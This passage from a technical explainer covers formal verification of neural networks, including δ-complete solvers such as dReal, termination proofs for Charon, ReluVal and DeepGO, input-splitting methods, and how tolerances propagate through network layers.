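1. It tries x = 2 and y = 8/3. This fits the two linear constraints, but y is above 1/x = 1/2. The number halfway between 1/2 and 8/3 is 19/12. If x > 12/19 and y > 19/12, then x·y > 1 and so y > 1/x. The method therefore adds the clause "x ≤ 12/19 or y ≤ 19/12".
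2. It keeps x = 2 and tries y = 84/55, about 1.53. The same calculation gives the clause "x ≤ 220/223 or y ≤ 223/220".
3. With x = 2, y would now have to be at least 1.5 and at most 1.014. Combining the new clause with y ≥ x/4 + 1 gives x ≤ 220/223. But the two linear constraints together require x ≥ 4/3, so the answer is "unsat".

This search may run forever if the linearisations exclude smaller and smaller areas. The remaining steps belong to a method for linear constraints that always terminates. Brauße and colleagues call a linearisation *ε-full* if it excludes every point within distance ε of the candidate. If all but finitely many linearisations are ε-full, candidates that violate the same constraint must eventually be at least ε apart. A bounded region has room for only finitely many such points, and the query has finitely many constraints, so the search ends.

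A tolerance makes it possible to find ε-full linearisations. For a constraint f ≥ 0, the extended method, δ-ksmt, calculates f at the candidate with an error of at most δ/4:

- If the result is at least −δ/2, the true value is at least −3δ/4. The candidate satisfies the weakened constraint f ≥ −δ.
- If the result is below −δ/2, the true value is below −δ/4. The method finds a distance within which f changes by at most δ/4. Since f is negative at all points within that distance, it can exclude them.

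If the candidate satisfies all the weakened constraints, the method returns "δ-sat". Otherwise it learns an ε-full linearisation and continues. This resembles the grid proof, but the method chooses points during the search, and one learned clause can rule out many points. The method also needs no condition on interval extensions, because it relies on accurate function values at points, which can be computed for every computable function.

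A single ε for the whole region can be smaller than necessary at some points. For example, with the constraint σ(z) ≤ 0.4 and δ = 0.01, sigmoid changes by δ/4 = 0.0025 over a distance of 0.01 near z = 0, but the same change takes a distance of about 4 near z = 10, where sigmoid is much flatter. Brauße and colleagues give a second version of the method that adapts ε to each candidate. It records how precisely the program had to read the candidate to calculate f. If the program needed only a few digits, every nearby point gives almost the same value, so the method can exclude a larger area. To keep these areas from shrinking to nothing, the method limits the length of the fractions it uses to approximate a candidate.

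Unlike the 2012 definition, δ-ksmt relaxes only the non-linear constraints. If every unit of a network has its own variable, the weighted sums and the final comparison of scores stay exact, and only the equations for sigmoid or tanh have a tolerance. ReLU consists of two linear cases, so a query about a ReLU network on a box contains no non-linear constraints and the answer is exact. For sigmoid networks, one still has to determine how far the errors in the units can move the final margin.

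### Checking one activation at a time

ICP may have to split along every variable, so its running time can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Two projects have applied dReal to networks by giving it queries with very few variables. One of them, *LinSyn* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022), uses dReal to check single activation functions.

Many fast verifiers enclose each activation between two linear bounds and combine these bounds across the layers. Experts usually derive the bounds by hand, which limits such tools to common functions such as ReLU and sigmoid. LinSyn finds them automatically. For an upper bound it works as follows:

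1. Calculate the activation at a few evenly spaced points, and use a linear program to find the lowest line that lies above all of them.
2. Use a fast numerical search to estimate how far the activation rises above this line between the points. Move the line up by that amount plus a small allowance.
3. Ask dReal, with δ = 10⁻⁷, whether the activation exceeds the line anywhere in the interval. If the answer is "unsat", the bound is proved. Otherwise, raise the line by 10⁻⁶ and ask again.

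For sigmoid on [−1, 3.5] with sample points at −1, 0.25, 1.5 and 2.75, the lowest line is 0.204x + 0.511. It lies about 0.016 below sigmoid near x = 0.91, so the second step has to raise it by that much. (The paper prints the line 0.104x + 0.649, which is below sigmoid at two of the four points.)

LinSyn accepts a line only after the solver returns "unsat", so the tolerance cannot make a bound wrong, only slightly higher than necessary. The loop must end because a δ-complete solver must return "unsat" once the line is more than δ above the activation everywhere. LinSyn can create this margin by moving the line, whereas the margin of a robustness query depends on the network.

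Paulsen and Wang built LinSyn into the verifier AutoLiRPA and compared it with that tool's own bounds on 100 test inputs per network, leaving out inputs that the network misclassified. The image networks have 2,608 units for handwritten digits (MNIST) and 5,376 for small colour photographs (CIFAR). The LSTMs, which read film reviews word by word, have 384 units per word. The table gives the share of inputs that each method proved robust, and the analysis time, for six of the nine networks:

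| Network | AutoLiRPA | With LinSyn |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Swish | 34%, 15 s | 76%, 796 s |
| MNIST, GELU | 1%, 359 s | 72%, 814 s |
| CIFAR, Swish | 3%, 69 s | 35%, 1,077 s |
| CIFAR, GELU | 0%, 1,217 s | 31%, 1,163 s |
| LSTM, sigmoid and tanh | 93%, 37 s | 91%, 1,074 s |
| LSTM, log-log | 16%, 1,072 s | 82%, 2,859 s |

Swish is x·σ(x). AutoLiRPA bounds x and σ(x) separately and then multiplies the bounds, which ignores that both depend on the same x. LinSyn avoids this by bounding the product as a whole. It does not have this advantage on the LSTM with sigmoid and tanh, where the products combine two independent variables.

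The running times are moderate because each dReal query involves one activation with one or two inputs, and finding a pair of bounds usually takes less than a hundredth of a second. A larger network needs more queries, but the queries don't become harder. With this approach, however, the verifier as a whole is not δ-complete, because correct linear bounds can still be too loose to settle a robustness query.

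### Verifying a perception network

In *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) gave dReal whole networks but kept the number of inputs small. Their network estimates a car's distance from a lane marker from a 16-by-16-pixel camera image. Searching all possible images would mean searching a 256-dimensional box, so they trained a second network, a *decoder*, to produce the image the camera would see at a given distance and angle. Together, the two networks form a function of only two inputs.

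The decoder has two layers of 64 ReLU units and a sigmoid output layer, and the distance network has 64 tanh units. Serrano and colleagues divided the range of distances and angles into 400 cells and used dReal to check, for each cell, whether the estimate was always within 0.25 metres of the true distance. dReal proved this for 218 cells, found a counterexample for 56 and reached no conclusion for 126. This took 208 hours with up to five cells running at once, or at most 2.6 hours of solver time per cell on average. dReal found counterexamples faster than proofs.

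In a second experiment, the decoder had a third input that controlled a gap in the lane marking, and the permitted error was 0.5 metres. Of the 242 cells, 89 ended with a proof, 88 with a counterexample and 65 without a conclusion.

In the inconclusive cells, dReal presumably returned "δ-sat" with a point that did not violate the property. Serrano and colleagues point out that rerunning dReal with a smaller δ may never settle whether the property holds there. The proofs also apply only to images that the decoder can produce, so their value for a real camera depends on how realistic those images are.

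These networks are tiny by today's standards, but a cell still took hours. Although reducing the query to two inputs made the search possible, it remained slow because each interval calculation has to pass through every layer of both networks.

### Choosing a value that works for every input

Some problems require finding a value of x such that a condition holds for every y. Minimizing a function f, for example, means finding an x with f(x) ≤ f(y) for all y. Choosing the parameters of a controller that must be safe in every state has the same form. Kong and colleagues extend ICP to these *exists-forall* problems.

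Kong and colleagues' solver keeps a box of possible values for x and looks for a y that rules some of them out. To minimise x² on [−1, 1], for example, it needs an x that satisfies x² ≤ y² for every y in that interval. The values x = 0.9 and y = 0.5 violate this condition, so the solver fixes y = 0.5 and prunes with x² ≤ 0.25, which leaves [−0.5, 0.5]. It then looks for another y, and splits the box when pruning no longer helps. A fast local search improves each y so that it prunes more. In this example, it would move y from 0.5 to 0 and leave only x = 0.

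The search for y is itself a nonlinear query, so the solver can answer it only up to a tolerance δ′. If the condition is g(x, y) ≥ 0, the solver may return a y for which g is slightly above 0 instead of below it, and such a y rules out no part of the box for x. If this keeps happening, the solver splits the box down to the minimum width and returns an arbitrary piece as "δ-sat".

To prevent this, Kong and colleagues search for a clear violation, g ≤ −ε, where ε is now a tolerance and not a box width. They choose the tolerances so that 0 < δ′ < ε < δ:

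- If the search succeeds, g is at most −ε + δ′. This is below 0 because δ′ < ε, so y is a genuine counterexample.
- If it answers "unsat", g is above −ε for every x in the box and every y. Since ε < δ, every x in the box satisfies the weakened condition g ≥ −δ.

Kong and colleagues derive δ-completeness from the 2012 theorem, using their stronger condition on pruning. For a single inequality, there is also a direct argument that the search ends. A genuine counterexample has a violation of at least ε − δ′ at some x in the box. By the condition on pruning, a box of width w can remain unchanged only if the violation is at most c·w everywhere in it. So once w is below (ε − δ′)/c, every counterexample removes part of the box. This can happen only finitely many times, because box endpoints are floating-point numbers and there are finitely many of those. The search therefore ends either with an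 empty box or with no counterexample remaining, and in the second case "δ-sat" is correct.

The experiments used ε = 0.99δ and δ′ = 0.98δ, a difference of only 0.01δ, so in the worst case the boxes must be about a hundred times narrower than a difference of δ would require. In practice the solver was fast on small problems. With δ = 0.0001, it came close to the known minimum of each of 24 test functions. Local search saved time on 21 of them, and with it the slowest took 42 seconds. One function has 252,004 local minima where an ordinary downhill search would get stuck, but the solver needed less than a hundredth of a second. The solver also found Lyapunov functions, which certify that a system is stable, for two small mechanical systems in 27 and 44 seconds.

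Engineers face a similar problem when they use a trained model to choose settings for a device. The manual of the Symbolic Machine Learning Prover, *SMLP* (2024), distinguishes *knobs*, which the engineer sets, from inputs, which can take any permitted value. A real device never matches its intended settings exactly, so the tool looks for a *stable configuration*, a choice of knob values p such that the model meets the requirement for every input and every choice p′ close enough to p. The user defines "close enough", for instance as a distance of at most r.

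Stability alone does not guarantee that such a search terminates. Suppose the solver tries p, finds a bad p′ within distance r, and excludes every candidate within r of p′. The next candidate can lie just outside the excluded area and arbitrarily close to p, so the solver may never run out of candidates. If the solver instead excludes everything within r + s of p′, for some small s > 0, each new candidate is more than s away from all earlier ones. If the range of the knobs is bounded, the solver can then try only finitely many candidates.

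Excluding a wider region makes the answer approximate. The search either finds a configuration that is stable up to distance r or proves that none is stable up to r + s, and both can be true of the same model. The search also terminates only if each step finishes. An exact solver can check a candidate if the model is a ReLU network and the requirements are linear, but for a sigmoid network the check itself needs a tolerance.

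## How is a network verifier made to terminate?

Charon, a verifier that Anderson and colleagues built for ReLU networks, combines a fast search for violations with a method for bounding the outputs. If neither settles the query, it splits the input region. The basic version may run forever. Changing one comparison makes it stop on every query and makes it δ-complete, meaning that it returns either a correct proof or an input whose margin is at most δ.

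### Search, prove or split

Given an input region and a required class, Charon works as follows:

1. Search the region for an input x* with as small a margin F(x*) as possible. If F(x*) ≤ 0, return x* as a counterexample.
2. Otherwise, calculate a set that contains every output the network can produce on the region. If the required class has the highest score everywhere in this set, return "verified".
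3. Otherwise, cut the region in two and apply the whole procedure to each piece. Return "verified" if both pieces are verified, and otherwise return the counterexample.

The search uses *projected gradient descent*, which starts at some input, repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which F falls fastest, and moves back to the nearest point of the region whenever a step leaves it. This is fast but can get stuck. The margin of the small network, F(x) = 1 − 3·max(0, x − 1), is flat to the left of x = 1, so on [−1, 2] a search that starts at 0 stays there and returns a margin of 1, although F(2) = −2. Splitting the region at 0.5 helps, because a search from the middle of the right-hand piece starts at 1.25 and descends to the violation at x = 2.

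The second step uses *abstract interpretation*, which calculates with simple shapes that enclose all possible values. Charon chooses between boxes and *zonotopes*, symmetric shapes with flat sides that can record how two quantities vary together. It can also use a union of several shapes. In one of the paper's examples, a single zonotope fails to prove the property because it includes a tie between the two scores. Using two zonotopes, one for each phase of a ReLU, excludes the tie and proves the property.

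Another example uses a network that computes "exclusive or" on the square [0.3, 0.7]². Charon can't prove the property on the whole square with a zonotope, so it cuts the square at 0.5 along the first input. A zonotope is then enough for the left half but not the right, so Charon cuts the right half at 0.42 along the other input. A box is enough for one of the two new pieces and a zonotope for the other. The proof is sound because the three pieces cover the square.

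### Why the procedure may run forever

If the search always found the true minimum, the procedure would always stop. It would find any violation at once, and if there was none, the bounds would eventually become tight enough for a proof. But gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the true minimum, and as Anderson and colleagues point out, a search that always did would decide robustness by itself.

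Two ReLUs can compute the margin F(x) = |3x − 1| on [0, 1] as max(0, 3x − 1) + max(0, 1 − 3x). It is 0 at x = 1/3 and positive everywhere else. A search that uses ordinary floating-point numbers only tries fractions whose denominator is a power of two, so it never tries 1/3 and, if the program calculates F exactly, never returns a violation. Some piece always contains 1/3, and no correct lower bound on F over that piece can be above 0, so the procedure keeps cutting this piece forever.

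If the pieces and their bounds keep shrinking, a run that never stops must converge to a point where the margin F is exactly 0. This is because the bounds prove the property on any small enough piece around a point with a positive margin, while a small enough piece around a point with a negative margin contains only violations, so any search finds one. The procedure therefore always stops if the smallest margin is above 0. It also stops if the smallest margin is below 0, as long as it works through the pieces level by level instead of finishing one half first. This leaves termination unresolved only when the smallest margin is exactly 0.

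Anderson and colleagues make the verifier terminate by replacing the test F(x*) ≤ 0 with F(x*) ≤ δ. With δ = 0.01, the search on |3x − 1| succeeds once it tests a point within 0.0033 of 1/3. When the piece containing 1/3 is narrower than 0.0033, every point in it passes the test.

### The two theorems

The *diameter* of a region is the largest distance between any two of its points. The termination theorem requires a region of finite diameter and makes two assumptions:

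- There is a number λ below 1 such that cutting a region of diameter D always leaves two pieces with diameters below λ·D.
- There is a number K such that, for a region of diameter D, the calculated set of outputs has a diameter below K·D.

K depends on the bounding method as well as the network. In the small network, wherever both ReLUs are active, one score changes at most 4 times as fast as the input and the other no faster than the input, so the outputs move at most √17 ≈ 4.1 times as far as the input. Interval bounds on a piece of width w, however, give a box of scores up to 4w by 3w. This box has a diameter of 5w, so K must be slightly above 5. Anderson and colleagues state that some K exists for intervals, zonotopes and unions of either.

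After k cuts, a piece of the original region has a diameter below λᵏ·D, so its set of outputs has a diameter below K·λᵏ·D. This is less than δ/2 once

k > log_λ(δ / (2·K·D)).

Suppose the search returns an x* with F(x*) > δ on such a piece. The required class then leads every other class by more than δ at x*. The scores at x* belong to the calculated set, and every other point in that set differs from them by less than δ/2 in each score. Within the set, the required class's score can fall by less than δ/2 and a rival's can rise by less than δ/2, so the lead shrinks by less than δ and stays above 0. The bounding step therefore returns "verified".

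At this depth, every piece yields either a δ-counterexample or a proof. The procedure never cuts deeper than this, so it examines only finitely many pieces and stops.

The procedure is δ-complete. Only the search can produce an answer other than "verified", and it returns x* only after checking that F(x*) ≤ δ. The rest of the procedure passes x* on unchanged, and x* is in the original region because every piece lies inside that region. A "verified" answer is still exact because the bounding step does not use δ.

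### Which cuts shrink a region?

Cutting anywhere except at the boundary of the region is not enough to satisfy the assumption about λ, although Anderson and colleagues remark that it is. For a rectangle with sides 1 and 0.01, halving the short side reduces the diameter from 1.00005 to 1.00001, so λ would have to be at least 0.99996. Thinner rectangles need a λ even closer to 1, and no single λ below 1 works for all of them. A rule that always halves the same side never gets the diameter below the length of the other side.

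The position of the cut matters even with one input. If the procedure cuts a quarter off the interval [0, 1], then an eighth, then a sixteenth, and so on, the remaining piece stays longer than 1/2.

Halving the longest side does satisfy the assumption. In a box with n sides, the square of the diameter is the sum of the squares of the sides, so the longest side s satisfies s² ≥ D²/n. Halving it reduces its square from s² to s²/4. The new squared diameter is therefore

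D² − (3/4)·s² ≤ D²·(1 − 3/(4n)),

and any λ above √(1 − 3/(4n)) will do.

Charon's own, more flexible rule cuts either the longest side or the input with the most influence on the score of the required class, at a point somewhere between the centre of the box and x*. If the cut would land on the boundary, the program moves it slightly inwards. The rule does not guarantee a fixed λ, because it might keep choosing a short but influential side or keep cutting very close to the boundary. Halving the longest side at every tenth level fixes this. The other cuts never make a piece larger, so the diameter shrinks by the factor λ at least once every ten levels, and the theorem holds with a depth limit about ten times as large.

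A learned *policy* chooses each cut and the shapes for the bounding step. It uses four numbers: the distance from the centre of the box to x*, the margin at x*, the size of the gradient there and the average side length. Anderson and colleagues trained it on 12 queries about the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. They tried different parameters to minimise the total solving time, counting each query not solved within 700 seconds as 1,400 seconds. A poor policy can make the verifier slow, and without a safeguard on the cuts it could prevent termination, but it cannot make a "verified" answer wrong.

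### How deep do the cuts go?

If K = 10, δ = 0.01 and the region has diameter D = 1, the output sets must shrink by a factor of 2·K·D/δ = 2,000. The table gives the depth limit from the theorem when the procedure always halves the longest side. It also gives the exact depth needed for a cube, where halving every side once takes n cuts, and the number of pieces if the procedure had to cut everywhere to that depth.

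| Inputs | Limit from the theorem | Depth for a cube | Pieces at that depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 | 2,048 |
| 5 | 94 | 55 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| 784 | about 16,000 | about 8,600 | about 10²⁵⁹² |

The theorem's limit for 784 inputs is nearly twice the true depth because it assumes the least favourable shape at every cut. An exhaustive search is infeasible at either depth. K matters less than the number of inputs, since multiplying K by a thousand adds only about ten halvings of each side. The procedure is useful in practice because it can often prove the property on large pieces without cutting them further.

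For example, in region B of the small network, [−1, 1.333], a verifier that bounds each score separately must narrow the piece at the right-hand end to less than 0.0005, which takes 13 halvings. Elsewhere, two or three halvings are usually enough. The whole proof needs 16 cuts and 17 pieces, while the grid procedure needs about 28,000 points.

That proof uses the original test, F ≤ 0. With δ = 0.01, a search that starts to the right of x = 1 reaches the end of the region and returns x = 1.333 as a δ-counterexample, although the property is true. A better search would not prevent this, because even a search that tests only the midpoint of each piece finds a margin below 0.01 after nine halvings at the right-hand end, four halvings before the proof would be complete.

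The result also depends on the order of the steps. Subtracting the scores before bounding them proves B in one step, but Charon searches first, so it may return a δ-counterexample before it calculates this bound. Bounding first would avoid such false alarms, and both theorems would still hold, because at the depth limit either the bounds prove the property or the search succeeds. But the verifier would then spend time bounding pieces on which a quick search finds a real violation.

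### Convergence without a stopping rule: ReluVal

Charon's closest predecessor is ReluVal, which Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) presented in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*. ReluVal also alternates between bounding and splitting, but it checks for violations only at a few sample points, by default the midpoint of each piece.

ReluVal computes bounds with *symbolic intervals*, which keep linear expressions in the inputs for as long as possible. For example, suppose x lies in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5], two hidden units compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is their difference. Ordinary intervals give [11, 27] − [5, 11] = [0, 22], which is too wide to prove that the output stays below 20. Symbolic intervals simplify the difference to x + 2y and give [6, 16]. If a ReLU can take either phase, ReluVal may have to replace an expression with plain numbers,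 which brings back some of the overestimate, and splitting then reduces it.

Wang and colleagues prove that the bounds converge. When each of the d sides of a region is divided into N equal parts, the calculated output interval is too wide by at most 2·L·w/N, where w is the width of the region and L plays the same role as K in Charon's proof. This result is correct if all Nᵈ boxes are combined, but the printed formula combines only the N boxes along the diagonal. For the function x − y on the unit square with N = 2, those two boxes give [−0.5, 0.5], although the true range is [−1, 1].

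Wang and colleagues describe this as convergence in finitely many steps. The bounds reach any chosen accuracy in finitely many steps, but that does not guarantee an answer. Any N above 2·L·w/m is enough for a proof when the smallest margin m is positive, but no N is enough when m is exactly 0. ReluVal therefore stops after a preset number of iterations and reports a timeout. Accepting sample points with F ≤ δ would remove the need for that limit, provided the cuts also shrink every piece.

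To choose a cut, ReluVal estimates the largest possible gradient for each input, multiplies it by the width of that side, and halves the side with the largest product. This avoids wasting cuts on a long side that hardly affects the output. If the output can only rise, or only fall, as an input grows, ReluVal checks just the two ends of that input's range and never cuts it. On ACAS Xu, ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex. Within four hours, it proved a property that Reluplex had not settled after more than five days.

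### A stopping rule from the Lipschitz constant: DeepGO

DeepGO is the tool in which Ruan and colleagues implemented their sawtooth search, and it has a tolerance in its stopping rule. Suppose it searches for the smallest margin F, with a Lipschitz constant K. Let l be the lowest point of the sawtooth and u the smallest margin found so far. For two neighbouring sample points a and b, the tooth between them has its tip at

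x = (a + b)/2 − (F(b) − F(a))/(2K), at height (F(a) + F(b))/2 − K·(b − a)/2.

DeepGO next runs the network below the lowest tip, and stops when u − l ≤ ε.

Ruan and colleagues argue that l must reach the true minimum because it keeps rising and never exceeds it, but such a sequence can level off below the minimum. Termination can be proved from the spacing of the sample points instead. Each new point is placed at the lowest tip, whose height is l. The margin at the nearest earlier point exceeds l by K times the distance between the two points, and that margin is at least u. So as long as u − l > ε, the new point is more than ε/K away from every earlier one. An interval of length s has room for at most K·s/ε + 1 such points, so the search must stop.

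On region B, with K = 3 and ε = 0.01, this limit is 700 runs of the network. DeepGO's method needs five, at −1, 1.333, 0.333, 0.9995 and −0.3335. After these runs, every tip has a height of 0.00025, so the smallest margin lies between 0.00025 and 0.001. The property is therefore true.

With a valid K, this method can be made δ-complete. If the search stops with l > 0, the property holds on the whole interval. Otherwise l ≤ 0, so u ≤ ε, and the input with margin u is a δ-counterexample for δ = ε. Treating u > 0 as a proof would be unsound, because the true minimum may be up to ε lower than u.

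DeepGO can also estimate K during the search by multiplying the steepest slope between neighbouring sample points by a factor above 1. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same rule. Ruan and colleagues say that this does not endanger convergence, since the estimate eventually exceeds the true constant as the points fill the interval. But the search may stop long before that, so its result is proved only if K is known to be large enough. For example, let F(x) = |3x − 1| − 1/2 on [0, 2/3]. F is 1/2 at both ends, so the estimated slope is 0, the sawtooth is flat and the gap u − l is 0. The search would stop at once and report a smallest margin of 1/2, although F(1/3) = −1/2.

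With several inputs, the errors of the nested searches add up. For eight inputs and a total tolerance of δ, each search can have a tolerance of only δ/8, which makes every level slower. The size of the network affects the running time much less, because the method only runs the network forwards. On six small networks with two inputs, DeepGO took between 0.4 and 15.1 seconds, while Reluplex timed out on four of them. Ruan and colleagues also analysed image networks with up to 19 layers, but let only eight pixels vary at a time. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) also identifies the number of varying inputs as DeepGO's limitation.

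### How Charon performed

Anderson and colleagues tested Charon on 602 queries about seven networks for handwritten digits and small colour photographs. Six networks had between 3 and 9 layers of 100 or 200 units, and the seventh was convolutional. Each query allowed every pixel above a certain brightness to become brighter, up to the maximum, and kept all other pixels fixed. Each query had a limit of 1,000 seconds of processor time.

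On the 585 queries about the six fully connected networks, Charon solved 2.6 times as many as ReluVal and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex, including every query that ReluVal solved. The difference was greatest for false properties, where Charon found violations in 123 queries, Reluplex in one and ReluVal in none. ReluVal's result is plausible because, in hundreds of dimensions, testing midpoints is a much weaker search than gradient descent.

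On true properties, ReluVal solved between 35% and 70% as many as Charon, depending on the network. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to Charon's learned policy, but the two tools also use different shapes for their bounds, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of learning.

They also compared Charon with AI², an earlier verifier that bounds the outputs once without splitting and cannot find violations. They had no access to the original AI² program, so they wrote their own version. Charon solved 59.7% more queries than AI² did with unions of up to 64 zonotopes, and 84.7% more than AI² did with single zonotopes.

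Charon never returned "unknown", but some queries still timed out. The theorem guarantees an answer after finitely many steps, but a network with hundreds of inputs can require far too many steps for any practical time limit.

### Making fewer cuts

More recent work tries to reduce the number of subproblems. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes each subproblem by a part of the input region and a set of fixed ReLU phases, so a verifier can split either one. *BernBRS* (2026) estimates at each step which split would tighten the bounds most, then either cuts one input or splits several hidden units together. Splitting p units together creates at most 2p + 1 subproblems instead of 3ᵖ. *BernBRS* always works on the subproblems with the largest estimated volume first.

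A cut can run at an angle to the sides of the box. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, give the example of a network that computes max(x, y) as max(0, x) + max(0, y − x) on the unit square. The output never exceeds 1, but cuts parallel to the sides fail to prove this. On a square piece of side s in the corner where x = y = 1, the symbolic upper bound is 1 + s/2, which is above 1 however small the piece is. A single cut along the line y = x proves the bound, because the output is y on one side and x on the other.

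The tool DCut derives slanted cuts from the linear bounds on an undecided ReLU. It needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal in about 94% of the ACAS Xu queries, and in one case 64 instead of 33,000. But it was faster in only about 12% of them, because each cut requires solving linear programs. Slanted cuts also don't guarantee termination, because if the lower and upper bounds on a ReLU's input differ, a third piece can remain between the two cuts where the ReLU's phase is still undecided.

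A verifier can also reuse earlier results. If a combination of ReLU phases is impossible on a box, it is impossible on every part of that box, so the verifier in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) passes such combinations on from each box to its parts.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reuses linear bounds that were too weak to prove the property on a whole box. Suppose a verifier has shown that F(x, y) ≥ x + y − 1/2 on the unit square. This proves the property wherever x + y > 1/2. The remaining points all lie in the square [0, 1/2]², so the verifier can discard three quarters of the region without cutting the box. A version that needs more computation also uses the linear bounds to tighten the bounds on hidden units directly.

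Zhou and colleagues added both versions to α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2025 competition. The table compares the original tool with the more expensive version on three sets of queries for which it splits the inputs:

| Queries | Subproblems before | Subproblems after | Time before | Time after | Proved before | Proved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 s | 169 s | 138 | 139 |
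| lsnc | 142 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 84 s | 40 | 40 |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 2,846 s | 194 | 194 |

On nn4sys, the extra work per subproblem took more time than it saved, but on harder queries the time saved determined whether the verifier finished. For one task about the stability of a flying robot's controller, the original tool did not finish within three days. The version that does less work per subproblem took 58 hours and 2.6 billion subproblems, and the one that does more took 22 hours and 1.1 billion.

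## What does δ measure in a network?

Charon and dReal both take a tolerance called δ, but setting it to 0.01 in both tools does not ask them the same question. Charon applies δ once, to the final margin. dReal applies it to every constraint in the query, so the permitted errors can add up. Other tools apply their tolerance somewhere else again:

| Tool | What the tolerance applies to | If the tool finds no proof, the smallest margin is at most |
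|---|---|---|
| Charon | the final margin | δ |
| DeepGO | each end of the computed output range | ε or 2ε |
| dReal | every constraint in the query | 5δ for the small network, as encoded below |
| LinSyn | the linear bound on one activation | no limit |

In the Charon paper, Anderson and colleagues define δ as a limit only on the difference between two scores. The paper's introduction describes a returned input as "within δ of being a true counterexample", which can be misread as a distance between inputs.

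For DeepGO, Ruan and colleagues let each end of the computed range lie up to ε outside the true range. (As printed, their definition would also accept a range that is far too small, which could make a proof unsound.) They put the error of the resulting safety decision at 2ε without deriving it. The factor of 2 makes sense if the computed minimum can be up to ε too high or too low. Only a computed minimum above ε then proves the property, so a network with a true minimum of 2ε may go unproved because its computed minimum is only ε. When the lower end comes from a valid sawtooth, it is never too high, so the error is ε instead of 2ε.

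The tolerance in Paulsen and Wang's LinSyn only makes the bound on an activation slightly looser. It does not limit the margin when the verifier fails to find a proof.

### From constraints to the margin

Suppose we give dReal the small network with one variable for the hidden unit h₁ and another, y, for the margin. The query asks for an x in the region such that

h₁ − max(0, x − 1) = 0
y − (1 − 3h₁) = 0
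y ≤ 0

Relaxing each line by δ gives

|h₁ − max(0, x − 1)| ≤ δ
|y − (1 − 3h₁)| ≤ δ
y ≤ δ

The first line now lets h₁ exceed its true value by δ, which lowers 1 − 3h₁ by 3δ. The second line lets y fall another δ, to as low as F(x) − 4δ. The last line accepts any y up to δ, so the relaxed query has a solution exactly when the smallest margin over the region is at most 5δ.

According to dReal's documentation, δ is 0.001 by default. With this encoding, dReal may then answer "δ-sat" for any region whose smallest margin is at most 0.005. It must return "unsat" on region A, where the smallest margin is 0.1, but it may return either answer on region B, where the smallest margin is 0.001. δ must be below 0.0002 to force "unsat" on B. If the tolerance applied only to the margin, any δ below 0.001 would be enough.

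The factor of 5 is a property of this encoding, not of the network. If we substitute the equations into each other to get the single constraint 1 − 3·max(0, x − 1) ≤ 0, the factor is 1. If we keep a separate equation for each of the two scores, it is 6. Multiplying both sides of the original equation for h₁ by 100 doesn't change its exact solutions, but it reduces the permitted error in h₁ to δ/100 and the factor from 5 to 2.03. Gao and colleagues call these perturbations "syntactic", which here means that their effect depends on how the formula is written.

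Two networks that compute the same function can have different factors. If we multiply the weight and bias of h₁ by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, every output stays the same because ReLU(10x) = 10 ReLU(x). But an error of δ in the new hidden unit lowers the margin by 0.3δ instead of 3δ, so the factor falls from 5 to 2.3. Such changes do not affect Charon's tolerance.

The input region can also expand. In Gao and colleagues' definition, the interval for each variable stays exact, so a box does not grow. But a Euclidean ball needs its own constraint, such as ε² − ‖x − x₀‖² ≥ 0. *Revisiting the Complexity of Stability of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) relaxes t ≥ 0 to t ≥ −δ, so when δ = 0.01, a ball of radius 0.1 grows to radius 0.141. The solver may then return an input outside the region the user asked about.

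For a fixed encoding on a box, setting δ to 0.01/5 = 0.002 ensures that every "δ-sat" from dReal comes with an input whose margin is at most 0.01. A smaller δ is also safe because, as *Delta-Decidability over the Reals* (2012) points out, every solution of a query weakened by a smaller δ also solves the query weakened by a larger one.

### Growth with depth

In a deeper network, later layers can magnify the errors permitted in earlier ones. Suppose each layer has its own equations, relaxed by δ, and can magnify an incoming error by at most a factor g. The last layer contributes δ, the one before it gδ, the one before that g²δ, and so on. With L layers, the total is

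δ·(1 + g + g² + … + g^(L−1)).

For g = 3 and ten layers, this is about 29,500δ, and the final inequality adds one more δ. At dReal's default setting, the solver could accept an input whose margin is almost 30. To limit the total to 0.01, δ would have to be about 3.4 × 10⁻⁷, and the solver would need much narrower boxes. If g is below 1, depth adds little to the sum, which never exceeds 2δ for g = 1/2.

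For ReLU and tanh, which never magnify a difference, a valid g is the largest sum of absolute incoming weights of any unit. Small improvements in this estimate can greatly reduce the total over many layers. Ruan and colleagues bound a sigmoid layer by half the norm of its weight matrix, but sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so a quarter of the norm is enough. If their bound gives g = 3, the better one gives g = 1.5, and the total for ten layers drops from about 29,500δ to 113δ.

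These totals are worst cases, reached only if every layer magnifies the errors fully at the same input and all the contributions push the margin in the same direction. Real networks usually damp some of the errors. A ReLU removes an error in its input if that input is well below 0, and a sigmoid passes on very little of an error if its input is far from 0. But we can't count on the errors to cancel, as random errors often do, because the solver accepts any combination of errors that makes the relaxed query true.

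A user who receives "δ-sat" doesn't need the worst case, because running the network once at the returned x gives the actual margin there, apart from rounding error. If the margin is 0 or less, x is a genuine counterexample. Otherwise, the margin shows how close the network comes to a violation at x.

### Tolerance on the output or on every neuron?

The calculation above partly answers the question that Isac and colleagues left open in 2023, of how a tolerance on the output relates to a tolerance on every neuron. Let C be the factor that converts a tolerance on every constraint into one on the margin, such as 5 in the small network. The argument has two directions:

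- An input with a margin of at most δ also solves the query in which every constraint has a tolerance of δ, because the hidden units can simply take their true values. So a procedure that is δ-complete for the margin is also δ-complete for all the constraints together.
- A solution of the query with a tolerance of δ/C on every constraint has a margin of at most δ. So a procedure for all the constraints, run with δ/C, is δ-complete for the margin.

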